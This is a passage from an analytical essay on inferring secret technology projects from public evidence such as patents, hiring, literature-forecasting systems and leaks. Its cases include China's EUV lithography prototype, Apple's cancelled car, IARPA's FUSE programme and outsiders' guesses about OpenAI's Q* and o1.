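Like Syria's suspected reactor, China's secret project to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest features on computer chips, relied on knowledge from abroad. But it left more public evidence, because Chinese companies and institutes were patenting parts of the technology. Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that a prototype was operating in Shenzhen by early 2025, so we can check how much that evidence had revealed.

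### What a patent application discloses, and when

A patent applicant has to describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. A published application usually also names the inventors and their employer. An analyst can therefore use it to learn who is working on what, often in more practical detail than a scientific paper provides.

In the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the United States adopted the usual rule of publishing patent applications after 18 months, granted or not, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Before that, its patent office published only the patents it granted, on average about three and a half years after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, describe a remaining loophole that lets applicants who seek no protection abroad keep an American application secret until the office grants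 the patent. For applications filed in 2005, half took more than 38 months to reach that point, and a tenth took more than 61. Few applicants use the loophole, probably because inventions valuable enough to hide usually merit protection abroad too.

Governments can keep an application secret for longer. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the American patent office can impose a secrecy order for a year and renew it for as long as officials think the invention threatens national security. An inventor who discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2023) identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders were later lifted, after about four years on average. Many covered radar, antennas or explosives, but a document from 1971 shows that officials had also considered restricting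 solar generators and computer-aided design. China has its own system of secret defence patents, so its published patents may leave out the most sensitive work.

An analyst would probably struggle to detect a secrecy order from missing citations. De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared earlier patents cited by secret applications with similar patents cited by ordinary applications. While the secrecy orders were in force, the first group received 41% fewer new citations, but that amounts to only one or two missing citations per patent. The researchers also knew which patents to examine only because the government had since lifted the orders.

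A company can disguise a patent application by filing through a subsidiary or a partner with an unfamiliar name, or by using vaguer words. Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, analysed the text of patents and found that after the 1999 law, the firms with the most to lose from disclosure changed their wording to obscure what it revealed about their business.

Some companies publish inventions to stop rivals from patenting them, a practice called defensive publishing. Ganglmair and Kann (2025), in *Looking for Innovation Beyond the Patent System*, studied *Research Disclosure*, a journal in which inventors have paid to publish for this purpose since the 1960s. They used a language model to match its articles with patents on similar technology. Many articles had appeared before anyone filed the most similar patent, so an analyst who reads only patents will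 miss some early work. They also cite interviews with 56 German industrial firms, seven in ten of which reported publishing defensively, for up to a third of their inventions. Such articles are hard to use as evidence of a hidden agenda. Inventors have been able to publish in the journal anonymously since 1968, and a company may publish an idea because it has no plans to use it.

### What rivals learned from earlier publication

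The 1999 law let economists measure how much people learn from patents, because it changed when the public could read American applications without changing much else about them. Hegde and colleagues studied 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a "twin" application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published after 18 months, so the twins were a comparison group. After the change, American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29% sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that inventors were avoiding work others had already done. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) also found less duplication.

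American inventors could already have read about these inventions in the European twins, but many apparently had not. The effect was larger when Hegde and colleagues used twins filed in Japan, where the patent office publishes in Japanese. Western analysts who don't read Chinese probably overlook a lot of Chinese patents for the same reason.

Earlier publication helped specialists most. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, compared patents filed just before the law took effect with those filed just after. Publishing a year earlier raised citations by 12% and slightly raised the share from closely related technologies. Citations grew about twice as much in patents filed by specialist attorney firms, for whom searching old patents is a large part of the work.

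Someone who finds a patent still has to work out what its owner is planning, and two other studies come closer to measuring that. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that companies in the biomedical industry licensed inventions about ten months sooner after the change. *Pre-grant Patent Disclosure and Analyst Forecast Accuracy* (Beyhaghi, Khashabi and Mohammadi, 2023) examined financial analysts, who try to predict a company's earnings from outside. The law made the most difference to companies in fields where the patent office had been slow, so the researchers compared companies by how long their patents had previously taken. Once the law applied, a delay one standard deviation longer went with a fall of about 24% in the analysts' average error.

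Outsiders do learn useful things from patents. But Beyhaghi and colleagues found that early publication helped less when a company's patents were unusually original or scientifically broad, the kind someone looking for a surprising project would most want to understand. The method also requires companies to patent heavily, as chip makers do but most AI laboratories don't.

### What was public about China's EUV machine

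A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate to print circuits on a silicon wafer. A standard formula gives the narrowest line it can print in one exposure:

$$\text{line width} = k \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and $k$ depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and have an $NA$ of 1.35. With $k$ at 0.28, they can print lines about 40 nanometres wide. An EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres. With an $NA$ of 0.33 and the same $k$, it could print lines about 11 nanometres wide.

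This light is very hard to make and control. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines. It makes the light by firing lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and focuses it with mirrors that take months to produce. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two more decades to get to commercial chips. Its machines cost about $250 million each. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep them out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there.

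China openly wanted to make its own chip-making machines. Government policy documents from 2019 onwards describe signing bonuses for semiconductor experts abroad, starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Patent applications showed who was working on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Huawei, the electronics company, applied in May 2021 to patent a way of evening out the light in an EUV machine, and the Chinese patent office published the application in November 2022. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese lithography company, applied in March 2023 to patent a device that generates EUV light, and the office published that application in September 2024.

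The most suggestive patents came from Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. After Lin moved to an optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai, Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 another of the academy's institutes, in Changchun, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. (AI companies' job advertisements, which come up later, can be just as revealing.)

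Anyone who put these facts together could see that China was working on EUV. Most analysts already believed that, and thought China would need about a decade to catch up. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

### What Reuters reported

The prototype already existed by then, according to Reuters. A team that included former ASML engineers had finished it early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Insiders compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, with Huawei coordinating thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country.

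This account rests mostly on anonymous sources. Two people with knowledge of the project described the prototype, others confirmed parts of the story, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government commented. It is weaker ground truth than the tour of Semipalatinsk, where visitors could inspect the buildings. But the sources openly described the machine's failings, which propagandists would probably have left out.

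Outsiders could tell little from the public evidence about how far the work had got, partly because patent applications are published long after they are filed. In April 2025 a reader could normally see only applications filed by October 2023, well before the prototype was complete. An application filed on the day the prototype first produced light would normally have become public in the second half of 2026. Some applicants ask for earlier publication, but those working on a secret project have no reason to.

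Another reason was that the team was copying existing machines, which left it little to patent because patent offices grant patents only for new inventions. The project employed about 100 recent graduates to reverse-engineer parts from EUV and DUV machines, and filmed each of them at their desk. It also salvaged components from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Some of these sales were public, and Reuters found that auctions in China were still offering old ASML equipment in October 2025. Such sales didn't necessarily point to the project, because factories that make ordinary chips also need spare parts.

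Recruitment was probably the best evidence, because people who had worked on ASML's machines knew things that the company had never published. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML employees since at least 2020. But the project made its hiring hard to detect by preferring recently retired engineers and giving recruits identity cards under false names. One recruit recognised former ASML colleagues inside the compound and had to call them by their aliases. Peierls had looked for physicists missing from German lecture lists, but that method would miss retired engineers, because nobody expects them to publish or teach. European privacy law also limits how closely ASML can track its former staff.

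Even a well-informed reader would have had trouble judging the patents, because a country with no working machine might have filed much the same ones. Kim Hyung-joon, a materials scientist at Seoul National University, said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that state-backed research projects in China are under pressure to show results. An institute can report a patent to its funders as a result long before anything works. Asia Times, citing Chinese media, reports that two teams were developing EUV light sources in parallel, so one team's patents might describe a design that the final machine will never use.

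### Were the sceptics wrong?

The prototype came years earlier than analysts had expected, as Reuters suggested, but the analysts were mostly predicting when China would match the West in making chips, which is still unknown. If China took as long as ASML did to get from a first prototype to commercial chips, it would have them in about 2043. It will probably be faster, because its engineers are copying a machine they know works. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the task was "technically feasible" and that the only question was how long it would take.

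In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described the EUV prototype as not yet having made any chips. In October, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His statement supports the general story but does not confirm that the Shenzhen machine exists.

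The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. The light source produced just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while commercial machines need hundreds. The company hoped to have a commercial version in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, named power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. The experts Jo interviewed doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

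Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thought China might be using the publicity to persuade the United States that its export restrictions were pointless. He recalled that China had announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years earlier, and he had not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Public demonstrations can therefore lead analysts to overestimate progress, just as secrecy can lead them to underestimate it. China hid a prototype of a whole machine while a start-up advertised a light source too weak to make chips commercially.

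Forecasts about China's simpler machines have done worse. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. These machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. A few weeks later, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing them, and that the first were due to reach Chinese chipmakers that year. The report came from The Information, a technology news site, which relied on two people familiar with the programme. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day.

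The forecast may still prove right about commercial scale. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) described the early deployment as limited, and James put Chinese output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. The machines may also contain foreign parts that no patent search would have revealed. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* investigation which found that the leading Chinese DUV machine used lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

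The investigation also shows why patents held under other names are a problem for analysts. Yuliangsheng, which helped develop the machine, began as part of SiCarrier. SiCarrier is an equipment maker that reportedly has close technical and business ties to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. An analyst who counted only the patents in Huawei's name would have missed SiCarrier's, but including them would have meant relying on a disputed connection.

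### Making advanced chips without EUV

SiCarrier's and Huawei's patents mattered more for judging how far China could get with the DUV machines it already had. Chipmakers can combine several steps to print finer patterns than a single DUV exposure allows. In *self-aligned quadruple patterning*, a factory prints a line, coats both of its sides with a thin film and removes the original, which leaves two narrower lines. Repeating the process leaves four. If the original lines repeat every 80 nanometres, the final ones repeat every 20. Each extra step adds cost and another chance to ruin the wafer.

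SiCarrier received a Chinese patent on a version of this technique in late 2023, and reporters noticed a similar Huawei application in March 2024. Many readers concluded that Huawei and its manufacturing partner, SMIC, were preparing to make "5-nanometre" chips without EUV. (Such names are labels for generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

Outsiders can check this kind of inference much more easily than most, because they can buy the product and take it apart. In 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that does this, found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. In September 2023 it found that SMIC had made the main processor in Huawei's new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with an improved 7-nanometre process. The phone had been on sale for nearly seven months when reporters noticed the Huawei patent application, so people could learn about the 7-nanometre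 chips from the phone before they could read about the application in the press.

Readers of the patents correctly inferred what the companies would try next, but the chip they expected had not appeared 21 months later. TechInsights found that Huawei's phones and laptops were still using 7-nanometre chips well into 2025. In December 2025 it reported that a newer phone had a denser SMIC chip, though one still clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre chips that TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea were making.

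Even the method was weaker evidence than it looked, because quadruple patterning was well known and Intel had used it in its own chips before it had EUV. Any company that could not buy EUV machines would have studied the method, whether or not the company was close to a product. Huawei has also talked openly about other ways to make up for its lack of EUV, including a chip design it calls LogicFolding.

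### Apple's cancelled car

Apple worked on a car from 2014 to 2024 but never sold one. It did not announce the car, but the project was hardly a secret. The company applied for patents on self-driving navigation, seats, windows and suspension. In 2017 it obtained a permit to test self-driving vehicles in California, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, said that it was working on autonomous systems. In 2018 Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst known for predicting Apple's products from its suppliers, expected an Apple car between 2023 and 2025. In February 2024 Apple told the roughly 2,000 people working on the car that it was cancelling the project.

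People who inferred from the patents that Apple was developing a car were right, but they mistook a research project for a promise of a product. A patent costs very little compared with a car factory, and a large company can patent thousands of ideas that it never uses. Apple also changed its mind several times about whether to build a whole car or only the self-driving system, and about how much of the driving the car would do. Patents from every version of the plan stayed in the databases and together looked like one steadily growing project.

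The table scores the main inferences.

| Inference | Field | Method | Purpose | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of patents and recruitment drives, before December 2025: China is developing its own EUV machine | Right | Partly right | Right | No claim | No claim |
| Most analysts, 2025: China needs about a decade to match Western chip-making | Right | No claim | Right | No claim | Not settled |
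| Readers of Huawei's and SiCarrier's patents, 2024: 5-nanometre chips without EUV are coming | Right | Partly right | Right | No claim | Too early, if they meant by 2025 |
| Apple watchers, 2018: Apple will sell a car by 2025 | Right | Partly right | Right | No claim | Wrong |

Purpose was easier to infer here than in Soviet biology, because a lithography machine has one obvious use and a company that patents car seats probably wants to use them in a car. Timing was harder, and the 18-month publication delay affects the end of a project as well as its beginning. An application that Apple filed in January 2024, a month before it abandoned its car project, would normally have become public around July 2025. Someone counting Apple's car patents could have kept finding new ones for more than a year after the project ended.

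## Machines that read the literature: the FUSE programme and its successors

One person can follow a company's patents but can't read everything the world's laboratories publish. In September 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began paying teams to build software that could. IARPA (2011) named the programme Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition, or FUSE, and said it would help identify emerging technologies worldwide from published papers and patents.

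IARPA wanted FUSE to forecast, two to five years ahead, which areas of research would grow rapidly, whoever was working on them. Flyorov and Keegan, by contrast, wanted to know what one rival was hiding. Forecasts like FUSE's are easier to test, because anyone can count the later papers.

### What the FUSE teams built

According to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, the programme was based on the hypothesis that a new technology leaves "discernible traces" in public papers and patents as it emerges. The software had to pick out promising technical terms and give analysts evidence for each choice. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* shows that the agency first wanted the software to read English and at least two other languages. It later settled for English and Chinese.

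One team led by the defence company BAE Systems built a system called ARBITER. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents* (Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues) describes more than 200 indicators. Many count how many inventors or organisations use a term each year. Others depend on wording. A phrase such as "we used X for" suggests that X already works, but if inventors keep contrasting X with older methods, it is probably still at an early stage. The team trained a statistical model on patents up to a given year and used it to forecast which terms would appear much more often three years later.

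The simple counts worked best. Their rank correlation with later growth was about 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After the researchers allowed for how often patents already used a term, the best remaining indicator, a count of sentences about practical uses, had a correlation of only 0.2. ARBITER was mostly predicting that terms already spreading would continue to spread. It was also much better at predicting whether use of a term would rise than how much it would rise.

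For English patents, precision and recall were both about 50%. For Chinese patents, precision was 61% and recall 47%. The researchers thought precision was higher in Chinese because a larger share of the Chinese terms became prominent. A higher base rate like this can raise precision even if the software is no better at analysing Chinese patents.

The team also published forecasts for ten computing terms, using data up to 2007. "Instant messaging" got one of the highest scores. ARBITER gave "quantum computing" a zero, a forecast of no growth in the term's use by 2010, because patents had rarely mentioned it. Yet "quantum computing" scored highest of the ten on an indicator that counts inventors who describe the term as an invention. An intelligence agency that wants to avoid surprises needs to notice a technology at about this stage, when there is little data on it.

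### How IARPA tested the forecasts

FUSE ran until 2017. Its founding manager, Dewey Murdick, later wrote about it with two specialists in mapping science in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020). They reported that the main difficulty was finding a defensible way to measure success. The programme tried comparing the software's rankings with experts' opinions, and comparing its chosen terms with how often people later used them. Small numbers were a problem, since a topic that goes from two papers to four has doubled. Information from after the forecast date also leaked into the training data.

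Users needed a standard they could understand, so the programme borrowed one from weather forecasting. Forecasters who predict a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half the storms that come. The *critical success index* combines the two kinds of error:

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

A forecaster with one hit, two false alarms and one miss scores 1/4, or 25%. That score became the threshold for forecasting research three years ahead.

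IARPA does not appear to have released an overall evaluation of FUSE. Its public page gives no scores and refers readers to Google Scholar for the teams' own papers, so outsiders can't tell which team did best, whether any system met the threshold, or whether an analyst ever learned something important from one. Some of the work continued in a programme called ForeST. IARPA says researchers in that programme used indicators from papers and patents to write questions for SciCast, a large public forecasting tournament.

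### Forecasting the growth of a citation cluster

Klavans and colleagues ran the clearest published test against the FUSE threshold after the programme ended. They sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters based on their citations to one another. Each cluster groups papers on the same problem, rather than people as a co-authorship network does, so one scientist can appear in several.

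The researchers measured a cluster's growth by its share of all the papers published in a year, which prevents a general rise in publishing from looking like a boom in one subject. They compared the share three years after the forecast with the cluster's highest share up to the forecast date:

$$\text{annual growth} = \left(\frac{\text{share in the target year}}{\text{share in the peak year}}\right)^{1/\text{years between them}} - 1$$

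Suppose a cluster has 60 papers out of 3 million in 2022, its best year so far, and 84 out of 3.2 million in 2025. Its share has risen from 20 to 26.25 papers per million, or 9.5% a year. That is above the 8% the researchers required for "exceptional" growth. But if the cluster had already reached 24 per million in 2020 and then declined, its growth since that peak would be only 1.8% a year, and it would not qualify.

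To forecast growth, they gave each cluster a score:

$$\text{score} = 0.292a + 0.473b + 0.100c + 0.113d$$

Here $a$ measures how recently the cluster reached its peak, $b$ how recent its papers are, $c$ whether its authors have begun citing newer work, and $d$ how many of its papers are in leading journals. All four are in standard deviations from the average cluster. In 2014 the cluster on software-defined networks, a way of controlling computer networks through software, had values of 3.47, 5.03, 0.54 and 3.12. Its score was 1.01 + 2.38 + 0.05 + 0.35, or about 3.80, the highest in computing. Over the next three years its share of the world's papers grew by 46% a year. Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters grew exceptionally, and one of the other two, on energy efficiency in mobile networks, shrank.

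About 5% of the computing clusters in this test grew exceptionally, so about 5% of random flags would have been correct. Of the method's flags, 43% were correct, and it identified 65% of the clusters that did grow exceptionally. It met the FUSE standard in six of nine broad fields.

Those figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers set the weights using forecasts from 2013 and 2014, which include the year of the computing results. They also decided how many clusters to flag after counting how many had grown, which nobody can do in advance. And they left out clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year, although a new line of research would usually first appear in a small cluster. With those clusters included, the method missed the 25% threshold in every year.

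The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built a similar four-measure model into its public Map of Science. Only about 10% of the clusters it flagged went on to extreme growth, according to *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. In the data for the replacement model, just under 9% of all clusters grew that fast. If the share was the same when the old model was in use, its flags were barely better than random.

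The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 measures. ETO found it far more accurate when tested on clusters that were not in the training data but came from the same years, 2015 to 2022. That doesn't show how accurate it will be when research changes direction. Its forecasts to 2028, made from data up to the end of 2025, will be a better test.

### Why CSET brought in experts

In the CSET report *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) concluded that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions." They proposed using data to choose what experts should discuss. They found 34,387 clusters of papers that included at least one from the US Defense Department or an affiliated institution. They kept the clusters that were mostly about AI, in which a defence paper was central or highly cited, and whose recent papers were often cited by other clusters.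 They showed the remaining 17 to six people who knew both AI and the department.

A fast-growing cluster on detecting forged images surprised the group and looked relevant to disinformation. Several other clusters together suggested that robots were getting better at navigating.

The experts also noticed that large language models were missing from the list, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Probasco and Schoeberl explain that papers lag behind discoveries and clusters lag behind papers. CSET redraws its clusters only every two years, so a very new subject can be hidden within an older one. Some organisations also publish less than others, and Chinese research is underrepresented in the data.

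Someone looking for hidden projects could easily misread a gap like this. Language models were absent because of how the researchers had built and filtered the list. The experts noticed the omission only because they already knew the subject was important, and they would not have noticed the absence of a technology they had never heard of.

### Language models as forecasters

FUSE's software counted terms and citations. A language model can read the papers and propose a specific next experiment, but its training data may already include the paper reporting that experiment. Researchers try to avoid this problem by testing the model on work published after its training data ends.

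In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two AI methods would do better in experiments. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older comparisons and tested it on 1,585 that each included at least one method published after June 2024, when the model's training data ended. The system could look up earlier papers but not later ones. It was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without the extra training was right about half the time.

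Researchers usually publish a new method because it beats the old ones, so a model could score well just by choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They also compared the system with 25 specialists on 45 harder pairs. The system got 64% right, and the specialists, voting in groups of five, got 49%, a difference of only seven pairs. The system was also right 64% of the time on unpublished projects, which could not have been in any model's training data.

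Later work suggests that the right training matters more than a bigger model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained for the task matched or beat the leading general models at predicting which of two research ideas would succeed. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models that reason well about science are not reliably good at forecasting it.

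Thinking of the right idea is much harder than choosing between two known ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models recent papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue next. They repeated this for twelve monthly cutoff dates, and another language model judged whether papers from the following three months or so matched the ideas. When GPT-4.1 worked straight from recent abstracts, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper 49% of the time. The rate rose to 76% when it first condensed the literature into a paragraph. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, reached 95%.

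The smaller model's ideas were also vaguer. Across the models tested for vagueness, the most specific forecasts had a match 21% of the time and the most general ones 41%. Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much of Qwen's lead came from vagueness, or rule out that the models had seen some of the later papers in training. In an earlier study by the same group, human judges agreed on what counts as a match only slightly more often than they would by chance.

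### From a whole field to one laboratory

In that experiment, each set of five ideas could match any of an average of 313 later papers. A single laboratory may publish only a handful of papers in the same period, and a forecast about its secret project is right only if it matches that one project.

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, came closer to this problem by predicting individual papers and the choices of named teams. They collected 98,000 AI papers and tested models on those from October 2024 onwards. In one test, a model saw the earlier works a paper drew on most and had to write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5, whose training data ended just before the test period, scored 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 10. Submitting one of the earlier works as the answer scored 4.31. Adding the authors' previous papers raised GPT-5's score only to 5.72, and a version that could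 search the whole earlier literature reached 5.86.

An analyst investigating a secret project has no list of the works it draws on. Ajith and colleagues also tested whether systems could predict such works, by giving them the names of a team's members and asking which earlier papers the team's next paper would rely on most. Each system got as many guesses as the paper had main sources. On average, about 6 or 7% of the guesses were right, which is far better than chance among hundreds of thousands of papers but much too low to identify a project. The systems did better at predicting co-authors, with 34% of guesses right, though simply naming a person's most frequent past collaborators got 28%.

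Some evidence suggests that a researcher's past papers reveal something about their unseen work. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) hid one paper by each researcher in a group and tested whether a model could match it to its author using the author's other papers. The model did better than chance even when the hidden paper shared no ideas with the visible ones, at least as the study catalogued ideas. But the model was choosing among papers that already existed, and an analyst trying to find out what a laboratory is hiding has no such list.

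As with the forecasts of expertise in nuclear research, a high score on published papers would not show that a model could predict work a laboratory does not publish. When Ajith and colleagues had their systems generate a year of imaginary papers, these were less varied and less novel than the real ones. Unusual projects are often the ones worth hiding, and a model that favours typical next steps will tend to miss them.

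The laboratory's own unpublished results would help most, but outsiders don't have them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), led by researchers at Amazon, tested models on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving the models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the real outcomes by 0.27. Those lessons could help more than switching models. A laboratory that has run thousands of private experiments can therefore predict its own next success much better than a rival that has the same model but only the public papers.

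Field forecasts also omit most of what an analyst would want to know about a secret project. They cover its field, sometimes its method, and a rough time period. None of the systems described here is designed to infer a project's purpose or scale.

Forecasts could still help an analyst interpret a laboratory's silence on a topic by estimating what it would have published if it had nothing to hide, but how much they help depends on their accuracy. If only 30% of laboratories with nothing to hide publish on a topic when a model predicts they will, one laboratory's silence is almost no evidence of a secret.

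## Guessing OpenAI's reasoning project from its papers, 2023–2025

Unlike forecasting software, people trying to work out what OpenAI was secretly building in late 2023 had a leak to work from. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) appeared just after OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its sources described a project called Q* and said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. One source said that the new model could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources, and that researchers were very optimistic about it even though it performed only at the level of grade-school students.

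Reuters had not seen the letter and could not check the claims. According to one source, OpenAI acknowledged the project in a message to staff. A spokesperson said the message alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

OpenAI's GPT-4 model could already solve most grade-school maths problems. Hunter Lightman (2023), then an OpenAI researcher, said in a public talk that July, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, that GPT-4 scored about 92% on a standard set of them. If the leak was accurate, the excitement was probably about how the new model solved the problems, or how fast it was improving. Outsiders knew the project's subject but had to guess its method.

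### Lambert's guess

On 24 November, two days after the Reuters report, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert published a detailed guess, _The Q\* hypothesis_ (2023), in his newsletter, Interconnects. He started with the name. In reinforcement learning, a _Q-value_ estimates how much reward a program can expect if it takes a particular action now and acts well afterwards. A\* is a classic algorithm that finds a route through a network by trying the most promising paths first. To Lambert, the combination suggested a search guided by estimates of value. He knew that Q\* could simply refer to the values under the best possible strategy, but he thought that name too silly for a genuine leak.

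Others made the same guess. _Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough_, a forum post, suggested that Q* combined Q-learning with A* and would be something like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Since these guesses were based on the same two-character name, their agreement was almost no evidence that they were right.

Lambert still had to explain what the program would search. He first thought of turns in a conversation, then found a better candidate in two lines of published research.

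The first was *tree-of-thoughts* prompting. A language model usually solves a problem by writing out one series of steps, called a *chain of thought*. In tree-of-thoughts prompting, it proposes several possible next steps, then several continuations of each, forming a tree of partial solutions. Five options at each of ten steps give nearly ten million complete paths, so the program needs a way to abandon bad ones early.

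OpenAI had published a possible way to do that in "Let's Verify Step by Step", a 2023 paper by Lightman and others. A *reward model* is a program trained to score another model's work. An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a whole solution, while a *process reward model* scores each step. In his talk, Lightman showed a solution to $x^2 = 4$ that reached the right answer through wrong steps. An outcome reward model would give it a high score, but a process reward model could mark down the wrong steps.

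OpenAI had paid people to label the individual steps in about 100,000 solutions. GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each problem in a harder set, taken from high-school competitions, and a reward model chose the best one. The chosen answer was right 78% of the time with process rewards and 72.4% with outcome rewards. GPT-4's most common answer was right 69.6% of the time.

Lambert proposed that Q* combined the two ideas. A model would write trees of reasoning steps, a process reward model would score every step, and reinforcement learning would train the model on the results. The "vast computing resources" would let AI systems do the scoring, which had been slow and expensive for people to do. Researchers had mostly tested both ideas on maths, which matched the leak. He thought the project was a much smaller leap than people believed.

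This was a sensible reading of OpenAI's work. Four months before the leak, anyone could have learned from Lightman's talk what his team wanted to do next. He had ended it with several open questions, including how to use the step labels to train a model that wrote better solutions. He had also said that OpenAI was exploring AI-generated training data.

But besides reading public papers, Lambert had been hearing about process reward models off the record for six months, and had heard rumours about OpenAI's training methods. Like Kucewicz, who read Soviet biology papers after émigrés had told him about a secret programme, he had some idea of what to look for.

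He also noticed that researchers had written a lot about process reward models but very little about using them in reinforcement learning, where he expected their "true power" to appear. A gap like that can mean that laboratories have succeeded and kept quiet, or that they have tried and failed, since researchers seldom publish failures. Later evidence made the second explanation look more likely.

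### What Noam Brown's move suggested

In 2023 OpenAI had also hired Noam Brown, who was known for programs that beat the best human poker players. Those programs had improved enormously when they could search through possibilities before acting. Before o1 came out, people said that Brown led a team working on search at OpenAI, which seemed to support Lambert's guess.

Brown's move was good evidence of the project's purpose. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview recorded after the model's release, he said he had joined OpenAI with the idea that ChatGPT didn't really think before responding. Game-playing programs did much better when they could think for longer, and he wanted to bring that benefit to language models.

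Brown's hiring was weaker evidence of OpenAI's method. He said in the same interview that the kind of tree search AlphaGo used does not even work in poker. He liked that o1's way of thinking for longer worked in many fields. An employer may hire a specialist because of the problem they have worked on, and the specialist may then solve it with different tools.

### Four explanations of o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The company said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that o1 improved with both more training and more time to think. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, but published a few examples. Because the project's field and purpose were now public, outsiders were trying to infer only how it worked.

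At first Lambert kept most of his theory. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* proposed that o1 had learned from a score for each step, and that when answering a question it wrote several candidates for each step and kept the best one. Lambert thought o1 was no larger than OpenAI's GPT-4o, yet OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, including the hidden reasoning. He guessed the extra charge covered candidates that users never saw. But the price could also have reflected what customers would pay when no competitor was yet selling anything similar.

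Later that autumn, Sasha Rush of Cornell University set out the possibilities in a lecture. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, described four "suspects":

| Explanation | How the model would learn | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
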